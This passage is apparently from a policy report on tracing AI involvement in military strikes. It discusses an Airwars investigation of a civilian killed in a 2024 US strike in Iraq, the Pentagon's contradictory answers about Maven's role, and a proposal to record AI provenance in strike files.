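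Investigators also need to know whether AI was involved, and the United States has said it cannot always tell. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An American strike in Iraq killed him in February 2024, during a night of attacks on more than 85 targets. That month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence, but his brother says it paid the family no compensation.

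When the journalists asked about AI, a military spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Both statements can be true only if "no indication" means that the records don't show whether AI was used, in which case the first answer is not evidence that people found the target without AI. Futurism reports that after the Minab strike, the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny that AI had played a role.

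Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian harm assessments and says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Adding a question about software to each assessment would help only if the strike file contained the answer. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that notice and the number of the original proposal into the strike file, an investigator could trace a strike back to the model that recommended it.
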